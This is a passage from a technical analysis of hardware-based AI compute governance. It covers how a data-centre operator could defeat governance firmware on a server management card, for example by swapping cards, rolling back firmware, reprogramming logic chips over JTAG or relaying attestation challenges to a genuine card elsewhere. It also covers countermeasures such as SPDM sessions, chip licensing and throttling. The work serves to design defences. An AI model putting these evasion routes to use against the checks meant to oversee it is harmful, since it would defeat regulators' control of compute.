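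HPE also allows pairing to be delayed. If the customer cannot find the iLO login when an engineer comes to replace a host board, the engineer installs the board anyway and leaves instructions for pairing it later.

Whether the server then continues to its operating system depends on a setting. HPE offers two policies for a host board that fails iLO's check:

- "Halt Boot On SPDM Failure" stops the start-up.
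- "No Policy" lets the server start normally, with an entry in the log.

An administrator chooses the policy and can also clear the log. Under the second policy, an operator could apparently use an official HPE card without pairing it.

A card from another maker would not run iLO, so it would neither check the host board nor apply HPE's policy. It would fail only if the host board rejected it. HPE describes the card checking the host board but not the host board checking the card, and the same is true of Argus. The automatic synchronisation might still cause trouble if the host board expects a particular response. Testing another maker's card in an HPE server would show whether it works.

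### Who can approve a new pairing

HPE's pairing helps an owner who worries that someone might switch the host board during shipping or a repair, because an outsider without the login cannot make the new board pass the check. The owner's administrator can still make it pass, since HPE gives the owner the login and the required privileges.

If an operator fits an HPE card without governance firmware, as in case B, the administrator can log in with the details on the tag and pair the card, and the status changes to `Success`. That status correctly shows that the two boards are paired, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether this is the approved card or which firmware it is running.

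HPE's check is more useful in case D, in which the operator moves the governed card elsewhere and keeps it reporting. When the card next starts, it should detect the wrong host board, and governance firmware could include the failed check in its reports. An operator with a second HPE host board could avoid the failure by pairing the card with that board. An adapter that only supplies power and a network connection would probably fail the check.

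Pairing would restrict the owner if someone else had to approve each new pair. For example, the host board could generate a fresh random number *r* and refuse to start with a new card until it received

approval = Sign<sub>authority</sub>(card identity ‖ host board identity ‖ *r*)

The two identities would tie the approval to one pair, and the random number would make it usable only once. The card would also have to prove its identity with a private key, and the host board would have to enforce the rule.

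HPE already holds some authority over its customers' servers. To recover a lost iLO 7 password, a customer emails HPE a one-time number and presumably receives a code in return. HPE reported in an April 2026 notice that this recovery process failed if the customer had deleted the built-in administrator account. A customer with another account that had enough privileges could restore the original password, but anyone else had to ask HPE to replace the card or system board. HPE has since fixed the fault.

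HPE also has Server Configuration Lock, which its security guide describes for earlier servers. The lock records a server's configuration and checks for changes to the processors, memory, expansion cards, firmware versions and security settings. If it finds a change, the server will not finish starting until someone enters a password. HPE can set this password at the factory and send it securely to the customer, so a thief or courier who has the server does not have the password. Nobody can reset the password if the customer loses it.

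In both procedures, HPE eventually gives control to the customer. For governance, the manufacturer or a regulator would have to keep that control and approve every repair, and a slow approval would leave an honest operator's server idle. Whoever approves repairs could also require the old card to be returned before approving a new one. Nvidia already requires customers to return failed cards, though for its own reasons. A return rule would make case D harder, because the operator could not report a card as broken and keep it running elsewhere.

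### Which cases each measure catches

The table assumes that inspectors visit, that they can recognise a copied seal, and that the host board enforces any outside approval.

| Measure | Case A: another maker's card | Case B: same model without the firmware | Case C: firmware changed on the original | Case D: original moved but still reporting | Case E: original restored before inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
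| Argus's internal lock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lid switch with its record on the card | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Inspection by eye | Yes | Only if the serial number differs | No | Depends on the replacement card | No |
| Seal between card and host board | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factory record checked by the operator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Factory record checked by an inspector | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |
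| HPE's pairing | No | No | No | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Pairing that needs outside approval | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The lid switch might help in cases D and E because the original card is still in use and its firmware could report that someone opened the server. This depends on the record of the opening surviving the card's removal.

Case C is the hardest for all these measures. HPE's platform certificate lists the server's factory firmware, but every legitimate update also makes the server differ from that list. To tell an approved update from a forbidden one, a regulator would need attestation of the current firmware.

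## Authenticating the card by cryptographic challenge

In a cryptographic challenge, the host board or a remote verifier asks the card for a signature that only an approved card could produce. Because the card answers at the time of the check, the challenge can reveal changed firmware as well as a changed card. Argus and Tahoe do not require this check, but SPDM, the DMTF standard for authenticating components, defines the messages for it. The main weakness is that a correct answer can come from a card that is not in the server.

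### How a device proves its identity

The card answers a challenge by signing a fresh random number with its private key. The proof depends on that key never leaving the card. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) recommends that each device generate its own identity key, because thieves could copy a key that the factory creates elsewhere and injects into the device. Many manufacturers prefer injection anyway because external equipment generates keys much faster.

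The random number prevents an operator from replaying recorded answers. In SPDM it is 32 bytes, giving about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so even a billion recordings would be useless. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) proves that, with a fresh challenge, the security of attestation against forgery reduces to the security of the signature. The proof does not cover genuine answers from the wrong place.

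The verifier also has to know whose public key it is using, because an operator could generate a new key pair and claim that it belongs to an approved card. The card therefore supplies a chain of certificates. In a typical chain, the maker's root key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs a certificate for the card's key. The verifier stores only the root's public key, which is its trust anchor, and checks each signature from the root down to the card.

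Whoever chooses the trust anchor decides which cards can pass. The Open Compute Project lets a device's owner add its own certificate chain or replace the original one, which helps a cloud company mark its own equipment. A verifier acting for a regulator would have to reject the owner's chain, because the operator could otherwise use it to certify an uncontrolled card.

SPDM also works without certificates. A maker can store one card's public key in the host board at the factory, and the board can then reject every other card, including genuine cards of the same model. If a repair replaced the card, someone would have to authorise the new card's key.

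### Reversing the usual roles

In SPDM, the BMC is normally the requester, and network adapters, drives and AI chips are the responders that answer its requests. NVIDIA (2025), for example, lists the SPDM requests that its devices answer. To authenticate a management card, which carries the BMC, the host board has to be the requester and the card the responder.

The SPDM protocol allows the host board to challenge the card. *Platform Security* (Ponnuru, 2020), a set of Dell slides, lists "hostile component insertion" among the risks and notes that any component can request authentication. Two devices can also authenticate each other, which DMTF's *SPDM Specification* treats as two separate connections. A card could therefore respond to the host board's challenge and still authenticate the GPUs. HPE's pairing follows the usual direction, in which the card checks the host board.

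The host board would need a chip that can act as requester, but its designer could use an existing protocol, SPDM. Version 1.0 dates from 2019 and version 1.4 from May 2025. In February 2026 the specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

### The SPDM exchange, message by message

Suppose that a security chip on the host board questions the card before allowing the main power supplies to start. The exchange has five stages:

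1. Capabilities. The host board asks which SPDM versions the card supports and what it can do. Most functions are optional, so a card can support SPDM without being able to prove its identity. The Open Compute Project has a stricter profile that requires certificates, challenges and measurements. It also recommends that devices report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power.
2. Algorithms. The host board lists the hash functions and signature methods it accepts, and the card chooses from the list.
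3. Certificates. The card sends a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the host board has already verified a chain with the same hash, it can skip the download. Otherwise it requests the chain in pieces. In an example from DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture* (2019), a chain of 2,560 bytes arrives in pieces of 2,048 and 512 bytes.
4. Challenge. The host board sends a random number. The card replies with a random number of its own, a hash of the certificate chain and a signature.
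5. Measurements. The host board sends another random number and asks for signed measurements. The card returns a series of blocks, which can cover its permanent start-up code, its replaceable firmware, its settings and whether someone has turned on debugging.

The signature in stage 4 covers the conversation as well as the random number:

signature = Sign<sub>card</sub>(capabilities ‖ algorithms ‖ certificates ‖ challenge ‖ reply)

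Each side keeps its own record of the messages. If a device on the connection changes a message, for example by deleting the stronger algorithms from the host board's list, the two records differ and the signature check fails. An uncontrolled card could copy an approved card's certificates, since they are public, but it would fail at stage 4 without the private key.

To rely fully on stage 5, the host board has to request a signature on the measurements, because otherwise nothing ties them to the card's key. It also has to know when the card took them, because some devices report values from their last reset, and the host board must reset them to get new ones.

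### What each answer proves

Suppose an operator installs a genuine Flex card running ordinary OpenBMC. Its certificates chain to a manufacturer the verifier trusts, and the card answers the challenge correctly. The measurements are accurate, because they contain the hash of OpenBMC. Every signature is valid, but the card has no governance firmware. The verifier can detect this only by comparing the hash with a list of approved firmware.

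The certificate and challenge therefore show that the device is genuine, and the measurements show which firmware it is running, but only the comparison shows that the card is governed.

The Open Compute Project mentions other common ways to decide whether to accept a device, some of which would be unsafe here. One is to rely on certification by a supplier the buyer does business with, but this shows only that the device is genuine. Another is to accept whatever the device reports the first time and then look for changes. If an operator installed an uncontrolled card before that first report, the card's firmware would become the standard for later checks.

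A list prepared in advance avoids this problem, but someone has to add each legitimate update before operators install it, or servers running it will fail the check. The list must also come from someone other than the operator.

Ungoverned firmware might try to report the hash of the governed version. To prevent this, permanent code on the card can measure the firmware before starting it and derive the signing key from the result:

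attestation key = KDF(device secret, hash of firmware)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns the two inputs into a key. If an operator changes the firmware, as in case C, the hash changes and the new firmware gets a different key. The new firmware cannot sign as the governed version because it never has access to the device secret or the old key. This method is optional in the Open Compute Project's document, so a regulator would have to specify it.

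### Old firmware and compromised keys

An old release can be as useful to an operator as altered firmware. If a maker added governance functions in release 9, release 8 still has a valid signature. Anti-rollback protection gives each release a security version number *s*. The card stores a minimum *m*, which can only increase, and starts a release only if

*s* ≥ *m*

Suppose release 8 has security number 3 and release 9 has number 4. Once the card has raised its minimum to 4, release 8 will not start. SPDM has a measurement block for the security number, so a verifier can also set its own minimum for cards that don't enforce one.

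The number indicates how recent the firmware's security fixes are, not what the firmware does. A maker that sold ungoverned cards for domestic servers might also number those cards' firmware 4, so the verifier would still need the approved list to distinguish it from approved firmware.

Keys can also become unsafe, and the verifier then has to stop accepting them. The Open Compute Project assigns the authority over each key as follows:

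| Key | Purpose | Who can revoke or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Identifies one device | The party that provisioned the device, though the document advises against it |
| Attestation key | Signs measurements | The device's owner |
| Provisioner's certificate key | Certifies identity keys | The provisioner |
| Firmware-signing key | Signs firmware | The firmware signer |
| Update key | Authorises changes to critical settings, including the list of firmware-signing keys | The updater, or a new owner after a transfer |

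An operator that extracted one card's identity key could make an uncontrolled card pass as that card. A stolen certificate-signing key would be much worse, because the thief could certify any number of cards.

The verifier needs an up-to-date list of revoked keys because it cannot rely on certificates expiring. DMTF recommends that the certificate in a device's first slot remain valid until the end of the year 9999, so that hardware does not stop working because of its age. A remote verifier can download the list, but a host board may have to receive it through the operator, who could withhold it.

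The update key is a bigger problem for governance. The owner normally supplies it and can use it to decide whose firmware the card accepts. The owner could therefore carry out case C without defeating any protection, although the measurements would reveal the change. The document also allows the provisioner to install its own update key and lock it permanently. A governed card would need a similar arrangement, with the maker or regulator holding the corresponding private key.

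### Remote attestation through the card's TPM

A remote verifier can also question the TPM on the card. As the server starts, software on the main processor hashes each program before running it and sends the result to the TPM. The TPM combines the results in a register, which starts at zero:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The final value depends on every program that ran and on their order. When the verifier sends a random number, the TPM signs it together with the register values.

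Each TPM has its own key, so a new card normally gives the server a new TPM identity. Suppose a regulator has recorded that server 17 uses key A, and after a swap the server responds with key B. A verifier that accepts any genuine TPM will accept the new card, because the TPM's manufacturer has certified key B. A verifier can detect the swap if it has enrolled the original TPM and compares the server's key with key A.

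Enrolment has to happen before the operator can change the card, preferably at the factory. In *SEDAT* (2021), a proof of concept for remote attestation, the platform's owner registers the device with the verifier, so an owner trying to avoid governance could register an uncontrolled card from the start.

An operator could still keep key A by moving Argus's removable TPM to the replacement card, but could not do this with Tahoe's built-in TPM.

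TPM evidence is also weak in case C. The registers contain what the main processor's software recorded, which may not include the BMC's firmware. If it doesn't, an operator can replace that firmware without changing the TPM's identity or register values.

### The relay problem

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes the cuckoo attack, in which every key and signature is genuine. A user, Alice, sends a challenge to the computer in front of her to check whether it is safe. Malware on that computer forwards the challenge to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has a genuine TPM. That TPM signs the challenge, the malware passes the answer back, and Alice wrongly concludes that the infected computer is safe.

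The attack works because a TPM's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some TPM. Parno expressed Alice's reasoning in formal logic and derived a contradiction, in which her computer is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty rule was

CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

If computer *c* reports that TPM *t* is installed in it, Alice concludes that the report is true. She needs better evidence than this report, such as a direct hardware connection to the TPM or a statement from someone she trusts about which TPM is inside.

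A management card can relay answers in the same way, which makes case D much harder to detect. The operator puts the uncontrolled card (U) in the server and keeps the original governed card (G) running elsewhere. When the host board sends a challenge, U forwards it to G. G signs the random number and accurately reports its own firmware, and U returns the answer to the host board.

The host board receives a genuine certificate, a fresh signature and approved measurements, so it starts the server under U's control. SPDM's protection against altered messages does not help, because U has not altered any. The correct answer shows that a governed card exists somewhere, but not that it controls this server.

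The operator is also in a stronger position than Parno's attacker. Parno assumed that Alice could vouch for the physical security of her own computer, and several of the proposed remedies depend on her help. One is to print a code for the TPM's key on the case so that she can check it against the key used in the response. An inspector could use such a label too, but the operator could replace it.

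Relay attacks are still a problem for recent systems. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers an attacker who runs a protected virtual machine on one computer and forwards its TPM requests to another. A crude relay fails because the two computers' measurements do not match, but an attacker who can make them match may succeed, and this would be easier for an operator with many identical servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a verifier that receives valid evidence from an attacker's machine alongside a trusted organisation's certificates and does not detect that they come from different sources.

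Enrolling each card for one server makes relaying less convenient. If the verifier accepts any governed card, a single card could answer challenges for every server in a data centre. With individual enrolment, an operator with 1,000 uncontrolled servers needs to keep 1,000 governed cards running. But the operator already owns those cards, so this probably wouldn't prevent relaying.

### A secret shared with one host board

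A host board and its original card could share a secret key *k*. SPDM supports such pre-shared keys. To check the card, the board sends a random number, and the card returns a code calculated from that number and *k*. Another company's card, or another card of the same model, does not have *k* and fails the check. Modified firmware on the original card might still have access to *k*, so the card should release *k* only to approved firmware.

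This does not stop a relay, because U can forward the number to G, which has the secret. The number is the same whether it reaches G directly from the host board or over a network, so G cannot detect the relay from it. A correct response requires the original card, but that card does not have to be in the slot.

### A session that protects the control signals

A better approach is for the host board to obey only the card it has authenticated. SPDM can create a secure session, in which the card and the host board agree on temporary keys during authentication and use them to protect later messages. A relay can carry these messages but cannot read them, alter them or create new ones.

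If the command to switch on the main power has to arrive in this session, only G can issue it, so the governed card stays in control despite the operator's relay. The session has to protect the commands themselves, because if the host board authenticated G and then accepted ordinary electrical signals from the slot, U could still control the board.

The card can authenticate the host board during the same exchange. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that this session-based form of mutual authentication has been recommended in SPDM since version 1.2.

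Protecting every LTPI frame would require a change to the link. The frames are 16 bytes long, and a typical authentication code would add another 16. At 100 MHz and two bits per cycle, sending a frame would take 1.6 microseconds instead of 0.8, plus the time for the cryptography. That should be fast enough for a power button or reset signal, but no published LTPI design includes authenticated frames.

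Protecting only the few commands that start or restrict the server would be easier. These could travel over an I2C channel as MCTP messages, since Ponnuru shows that MCTP already has a message type for encrypted SPDM traffic. The extra processing should matter little for occasional commands. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) tested an emulated hard drive and found a large drop in its maximum sequential speed, but a negligible effect on mixed random reads and writes.

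A protected session leaves three gaps:

- U could discard a message from G, such as an order to reduce power. The host board would have to require regular messages and treat silence as a failure. SPDM has an optional heartbeat message that could serve this purpose.
- U could avoid the session by using other contacts. Through JTAG, for instance, it might reprogram the host board's logic chip and remove the check. The host board would have to block that route, and also check the boot firmware that arrives from the card.
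- G could control the server over a long-distance network. Its licence checks and power limits would still work, but its location reports would describe the wrong place.

### Limits on response time

A relay takes time, so the host board could reject slow answers. The difficulty is that a signature also takes time, and not always the same amount. If the normal response time varies by *δ* and a signal travels at speed *v*, the relay can hide at a distance of up to

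*d* = *v* × *δ* / 2

Parno found that the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to sign, with considerable variation. Light can circle the Earth almost four times in half a second, so a time limit was useless against a relay. Even if a modern card's response time varied by only one millisecond, the relay could be 100 km away by fibre. Limiting the distance to 10 metres would require a variation below 0.1 microseconds, which is less than the time it takes to send one LTPI frame at 100 MHz.

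Distance-bounding protocols avoid this by keeping signatures out of the timed part. The verifier sends a single random bit, and the device immediately returns a bit that depends on it and on a secret. They repeat this many times. A device that has to guess each answer passes *r* rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>*r*</sup>, or about one in four billion for 32 rounds. Both boards would need special circuits to exchange bits quickly enough.

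*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) rejects distance bounding for its own purpose because the verifier must be physically close to the device and the device must cooperate. Neither condition is a problem for a host board, which is beside the card and can withhold power if the card does not respond. But a limit on response time could not rule out a governed card on an adapter in the same rack. The limit is most useful for keeping the card near the server whose location the card reports.

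### Keys tied to the host board

Parno suggested that a trusted third party issue a certificate naming both the TPM and the machine that contains it. A server maker could issue one at the factory for each pair of card and host board. A remote verifier would then know which card to expect, but the certificate would remain valid after the operator moved the card.

Parno thought a dedicated hardware connection to the TPM would be the most secure solution, although it would need cooperation across the industry. This solution assumes that the TPM is a permanent part of the computer. In a DC-SCM server, the connector already provides direct wires, but they lead to whichever card is in the slot.

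The key can instead depend on the machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two programs in protected areas of the same machine independently derive the same key from it. One encrypts the verifier's random number and the other decrypts it. If an attacker forwards the request to a different machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. A management card and host board do not share a chip as these programs do, so the method would not work for them without changes.

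A designer could solder a security chip to the host board and give it a certified key. After starting a protected session with the card, this chip could answer the remote verifier's random number *n*:

evidence = Sign<sub>board</sub>(*n* ‖ card identity ‖ card measurements)

The key would stay in the server when the card was removed, so a location check could measure the distance to the server. The session would show that the named card was giving the commands. An operator might still move the GPUs to an ordinary host board, so the AI chips would ideally require this evidence too.

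### Which cases each check handles

All these checks assume that the operator cannot extract private keys. Parno warned that cutting off a computer's network would not stop a cuckoo attack, because an attacker who had extracted a TPM's key could put it in the local malware. Similarly, an operator who extracted G's keys could copy them to U, which would then pass these checks without a relay.

The table also assumes that a failed check has consequences and that the operator uses a relay only in case D. For case E, the table shows whether the check would detect the uncontrolled card while that card was in use.

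| Check | Case A: another maker's card | Case B: same model without the firmware | Case C: firmware changed on the original | Case D: original moved but still reporting | Case E: original restored before inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and challenge | Only if the verifier does not trust that maker | No | No | No | Same as A or B |
| Measurements compared with an approved list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
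| Enrolled TPM identity | Yes, unless the TPM moves too | Yes, unless the TPM moves too | No | No | Yes, unless the TPM moves too |
| Secret shared with one host board | Yes | Yes | Only if the secret depends on approved firmware | No | Yes |
| Approved measurements and a response-time limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the original is too far away | Yes |
| Approved measurements and protected control commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for control, no for location | Yes |
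| The same, with a key fixed to the host board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A challenge made only during an inspection would miss case E, so either the host board has to challenge the card at every start, or a remote verifier has to challenge it often and keep the results.

Counters could also provide evidence of a temporary swap. The Open Compute Project allows a device to count its secure starts and include the total in its attestation. If the host board kept a similar count, an inspector could compare the two. If the board had started 15 times since the last visit but the card only 12, the difference would need an explanation. Some devices restart in certain power states, so the designer would have to make sure both counters recorded the same events.

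## Where the checking logic should sit and what it should do after a failure

An operator who removes a management card also removes every check that runs on it, so a check that can catch an uncontrolled card has to run somewhere else. The four candidates are the logic chip on the host board, the main processor, the AI chip and a remote service. They differ in what information they can access and who can alter them. Only some could gain the check through an update to servers already in use.

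### The host board's logic chip

The logic chip is well placed to act because it connects directly to the slot and switches on the main power supplies. It could keep the server off until the card passes an SPDM challenge. If the chip is too small for the cryptography, a security chip beside it could run the challenge and send it the result.

The card can rewrite the logic chip through JTAG, a serial port originally designed for testing circuit boards. A controller can use it to load a new configuration into a chip. On an Argus server the controller is the BMC, and five contacts on the connector carry its JTAG signals to the host board. Nguyen and colleagues list programming the board's logic chips as a normal use, which lets an owner fix a fault in thousands of servers over the network. But if the logic chip also checks the card, an uncontrolled card could load a configuration that accepts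 any card.

Disconnecting JTAG might not be enough. The card also controls an SPI link for reaching devices such as the host board's logic chip, and Nguyen and colleagues give the same chip as an example of a device on one of the I2C buses. Whether these links can change its configuration depends on the host board, which Argus does not specify. A designer would have to protect every route:

- The chip should load only configurations signed with a key that the operator does not hold. Some logic chips can already check their own configuration, including the one on the Argus card.
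- It should reject older signed configurations that lack the check.
- The host board should keep the update routes closed until the card has passed, except in a repair mode in which the main power stays off.
- The chip should keep a backup configuration that the card cannot erase. Otherwise a faulty update could make it reject every card, and nobody could correct the fault through the card.

A server maker could add the check to existing servers through a configuration update if their logic chips had enough spare capacity. But if the chip does not verify update signatures, the operator could remove the check the same way.

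JTAG can also give the BMC access to the main processor's debugging functions. An uncontrolled card might use them to interfere with a check that runs on the processor, so the maker of a governed server would have to lock them too.

### The main processor and its boot firmware

Many servers already have a boot check that starts outside the management card. Intel's version is Boot Guard. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a technical guide, lists the keys and hashes it uses, which form a chain:

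1. The processor's built-in microcode uses a key in the processor to check a small program from Intel, the Authenticated Code Module (ACM).
2. The ACM checks a file called the key manifest against a hash in the chipset.
3. The ACM uses a key from that file to check another file, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains a hash of the initial boot block, the first piece of the server maker's own firmware. The ACM checks the boot block against it.

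The initial boot block then verifies the rest of the firmware, according to *Additional Control Flows*, a document from the open-source firmware project TianoCore. On a server with an Argus card, the manifests and the boot block come from flash memory on the card. But the verification chain starts from a key in the processor and a hash in the chipset, both on the host board, so it still works after a card swap.

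AMD's Platform Secure Boot uses fuses in the processor to tie it permanently to a server maker's signing key. AMD told ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, that its processors leave the factory unlocked. A processor locks the first time it starts on a host board with the feature enabled, and from then on it works only with boards that use the same key. ServeTheHome had discovered this by accident in 2018, when a processor it had tried in a Dell server no longer worked in its other test machines.

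Both checks prove that the holder of a particular key signed the first firmware the processor ran. NCC Group judged that they protect against an attacker who replaces or reprograms the flash memory. They do not show which card holds that memory or anything about the BMC's firmware. Boot Guard also has a mode that only records what started and, according to Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard*, does not halt on an error.

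The signed boot firmware could fill the gap by challenging the card before loading the operating system, but the operator could look for genuine firmware that never contained the challenge, such as an older release. To block older releases, the host board would have to store the minimum version number for anti-rollback protection, because a number stored on the card would be removed with it.

Another source is an ungoverned model from the same maker. ServeTheHome points out that a manufacturer could sell the same motherboard to several large cloud companies and sign each company's firmware differently. Makers could similarly use a separate key for governed servers, so that their processors would refuse firmware from the ungoverned model.

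On an AMD server, however, the operator could fit a new, unlocked processor. Wccftech's *Lenovo vendor locking Ryzen-based systems through AMD Platform Secure Boot* gives $10,000 as a possible price for two server processors, a small sum compared with the price of eight data-centre GPUs. Intel keeps the hash in the chipset, so replacing only the processor would not help.

Some makers start the check in the BMC instead. HPE told ServeTheHome in September 2020 that it does not fuse its key into AMD processors and puts its root of trust in its own BMC chip. If the BMC is on a management card, removing the card also removes this check. According to NCC Group, Dell's 15th-generation servers had both kinds of check, since iDRAC also verified the boot firmware before the main system powered on. If Dell has kept this arrangement on servers with management cards, a swap would remove iDRAC's check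 but not the processor's.

A maker could add a challenge to existing servers through a boot firmware update, but could not change fuses that are already set.

### The AI chip's own root of trust

The AI chip is the strongest place for a check, because an operator who replaces it gives up the computing power that the rules are meant to control. The operator can replace a management card, a host board or a main processor without losing that power. Nvidia's H100 already has factory-installed keys, checks its firmware's signature at start-up and can produce signed reports on its state, according to Ansari.

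But in SPDM the AI chip normally answers the management controller's requests and does not challenge the controller to prove its identity. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, requires add-in AI cards to let the controller set a power cap. An uncontrolled replacement management card could therefore raise a cap that a governed card had set, so a limit that has to survive a swap must come from the AI chip itself.

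Offline licensing provides such a limit without examining the management card at all. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that meters its own use and slows down or stops when it has used up its licence. Each licence permits a certain amount of work. The chip accepts licence *L* only if all of these are true:

- signature(*L*) is valid
- device(*L*) = this chip
- number(*L*) > number of the last licence used

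The signature prevents forgery, the device number stops an operator from sharing one licence among many chips, and the rising licence number prevents reuse. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers or energy, but O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and a good proxy for the computation in AI training. A chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles per second takes 30 days to complete about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A licence for that many cycles would last longer than 30 days if the chip were sometimes off, and the chip would not need to know the date to enforce it.

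The proposal has known weaknesses. An operator might tamper with the meter, bypass the restriction or interfere with the mechanism while the chip is off. The chip also needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power. One design makes the mechanism harder to remove by spreading it across the chip in small blocks, each of which controls a piece of essential logic. Ansari reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In April 2026 Ansari still rated these off-switches as needing research and development.

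Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are meant to enforce more complicated rules, such as limits on how a developer trains a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure can just show that someone has opened it. To guarantee that future use follows the rules, it has to disable the AI chip permanently before an intruder can bypass them or extract the keys.

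The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip or replace an existing component, such as the network adapter. If it were on a management card, the enclosure would have to cover the card too. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much routing all of the AI chip's data through a guarantee processor would slow the chip.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but building them into AI chips would take much longer. By their estimate, changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. A licence check in firmware could reach existing chips sooner, but only with the chip maker's help.

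### A remote service

The operator cannot alter a remote checking service, and whoever runs the service can update its rules at any time. The service can also store each server's earlier responses. But it depends on the server for evidence, and it needs a component in the server to carry out its decisions.

Some existing servers can supply useful evidence. HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* describes how a remote program can request signed measurements from the server's TPM through iLO, including measurements of iLO's own firmware. On these servers, a regulator's service could detect changed BMC firmware (case C) without new hardware, although a relay could still defeat the check. The program should supply its own random number, because iLO generates one if the program does not. The owner controls the settings that make the measurements available, so the service would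 have to treat a missing response as a failure.

O'Gara and colleagues also ask how location checks could work in data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. The same problem applies here. Someone could carry challenges and answers in and out by hand, but the service could then no longer reject answers for arriving late.

The four verifiers compare as follows:

| Verifier | What it can check | Who could alter it | Whether existing servers could gain it by update | What it can do after a failure |
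|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host board's logic chip | The card's answers and control signals | The card, unless the designer protects every update route | Sometimes, but the operator may be able to remove it | Withhold the main power |
| Main processor and boot firmware | The boot firmware's signature, and the card's answers if the firmware requests them | The holder of the signing key, or on AMD servers an operator with an unlocked processor | Yes for the firmware, no for fuses already set | Stop the start-up |
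| AI chip | Its own use and licence, and the card only with new functions | The chip maker | Yes for firmware, no for new circuits | Slow or stop itself |
| Remote service | Signed evidence from the server over time | Whoever runs the service | Yes, if the server can already produce the evidence | Alert a regulator or withhold a licence |

A remote service and an AI chip would work well together. The service can evaluate the evidence and issue licences, and the chip can enforce them without any information about the card. Evidence from a chip fixed to the host board would still be useful, because it could show the service which card controls the server.

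### If a trusted verifier exists, why use the card?

All of these arrangements face the same objection. The card cannot be trusted to verify itself, so the regulator needs a trusted component outside it. But if such a component exists, the regulator could put the governance functions there and ignore the card.

Engineers usually reply that a small, fixed check is easier to secure than a full set of governance functions. The verifier only has to check a signature, compare a hash and hold back one signal, while governance firmware has to communicate over a network, keep an inventory and change whenever the rules do. The verifier can also be smaller. Ansari describes a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, while OpenBMC is a Linux system with a web interface, and Argus gives the BMC 128 MB of flash memory.

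Intel's experience with Boot Guard supports only part of this reply. The ACM is a signed program with a narrow job, but Intel's engineers still added several layers of protection to limit the damage from undiscovered bugs (Intel, 2024). One keeps a second copy of the program's return addresses, so that an attacker who overwrites the first copy triggers an error. Another stops the program from running data as code. Intel admits that "developing bug-free code is hard" and that hardening cannot guarantee the absence of bugs. A small check has fewer places for bugs, but it still needs expert review. Boot Guard is also designed to protect the computer's operator, so its record does not show how well it would withstand an attack by the operator.

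It may also be unwise to make the check completely fixed, because a long-lived verifier needs either a signature method that will last or a secure way to change it. Intel cites predictions that quantum computers could weaken today's signature methods by about 2030, when a server bought now could still be in use, and has therefore added a newer method to the ACM. The newer method's private keys can sign only a limited number of messages. That is fine for occasional firmware releases but could be awkward for daily licences, since a million chips would need 365 million signatures a year.

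Whether the objection holds depends on the governance function. Checking a licence takes about as much logic as checking the card, so it makes more sense to check the licence in the AI chip and leave the card out. An inventory or location report needs a network connection, and an inventory also needs access to the server's other parts. The card already has both, so using it with a small external verifier would save a lot of work.

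The objection also applies to a verifier on the host board, because the operator could move the GPUs to another board. Adding another verifier to check the host board would only create the same problem for that verifier. The AI chip is the natural place for the checking logic, because the operator cannot do without it.

### Choosing a response

The mildest response to a failed check is to log the failure. This doesn't stop legitimate work, but the log is useless to a regulator if it is stored on the card or the operator can clear it.

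An alert sent directly to the regulator puts the evidence out of the operator's reach. HPE's system can send alerts over the network, but it leaves SPDM checks off by default because many components do not support them. With the checks on, a component that either fails or cannot respond changes the server's overall security status to "Risk", so a regulator would receive many alerts about old network adapters. For management cards, the regulator could require every approved model to support the check and then treat a missing response as a failure.

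Limiting performance makes evasion less worthwhile without stopping the server completely. Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such GPUs would do the work of 100, which is enough to test them after a repair but not to train a leading model.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a more adjustable version. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted its L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. With one eighth of the cache capacity, the main calculation for reading a prompt ran 80% slower, but the one for generating an answer hardly changed. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed generation instead and hardly affected prompt reading. A limit on general AI use would therefore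 have to restrict more than one thing. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles of a change, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

They mainly worry about dangerous AI models, but they also consider malicious people with physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the chip's hardware. They simulated running models but not training them. An 80% reduction would also leave an operator with 10,000 GPUs the equivalent of 2,000, so it might be too weak for a large company.

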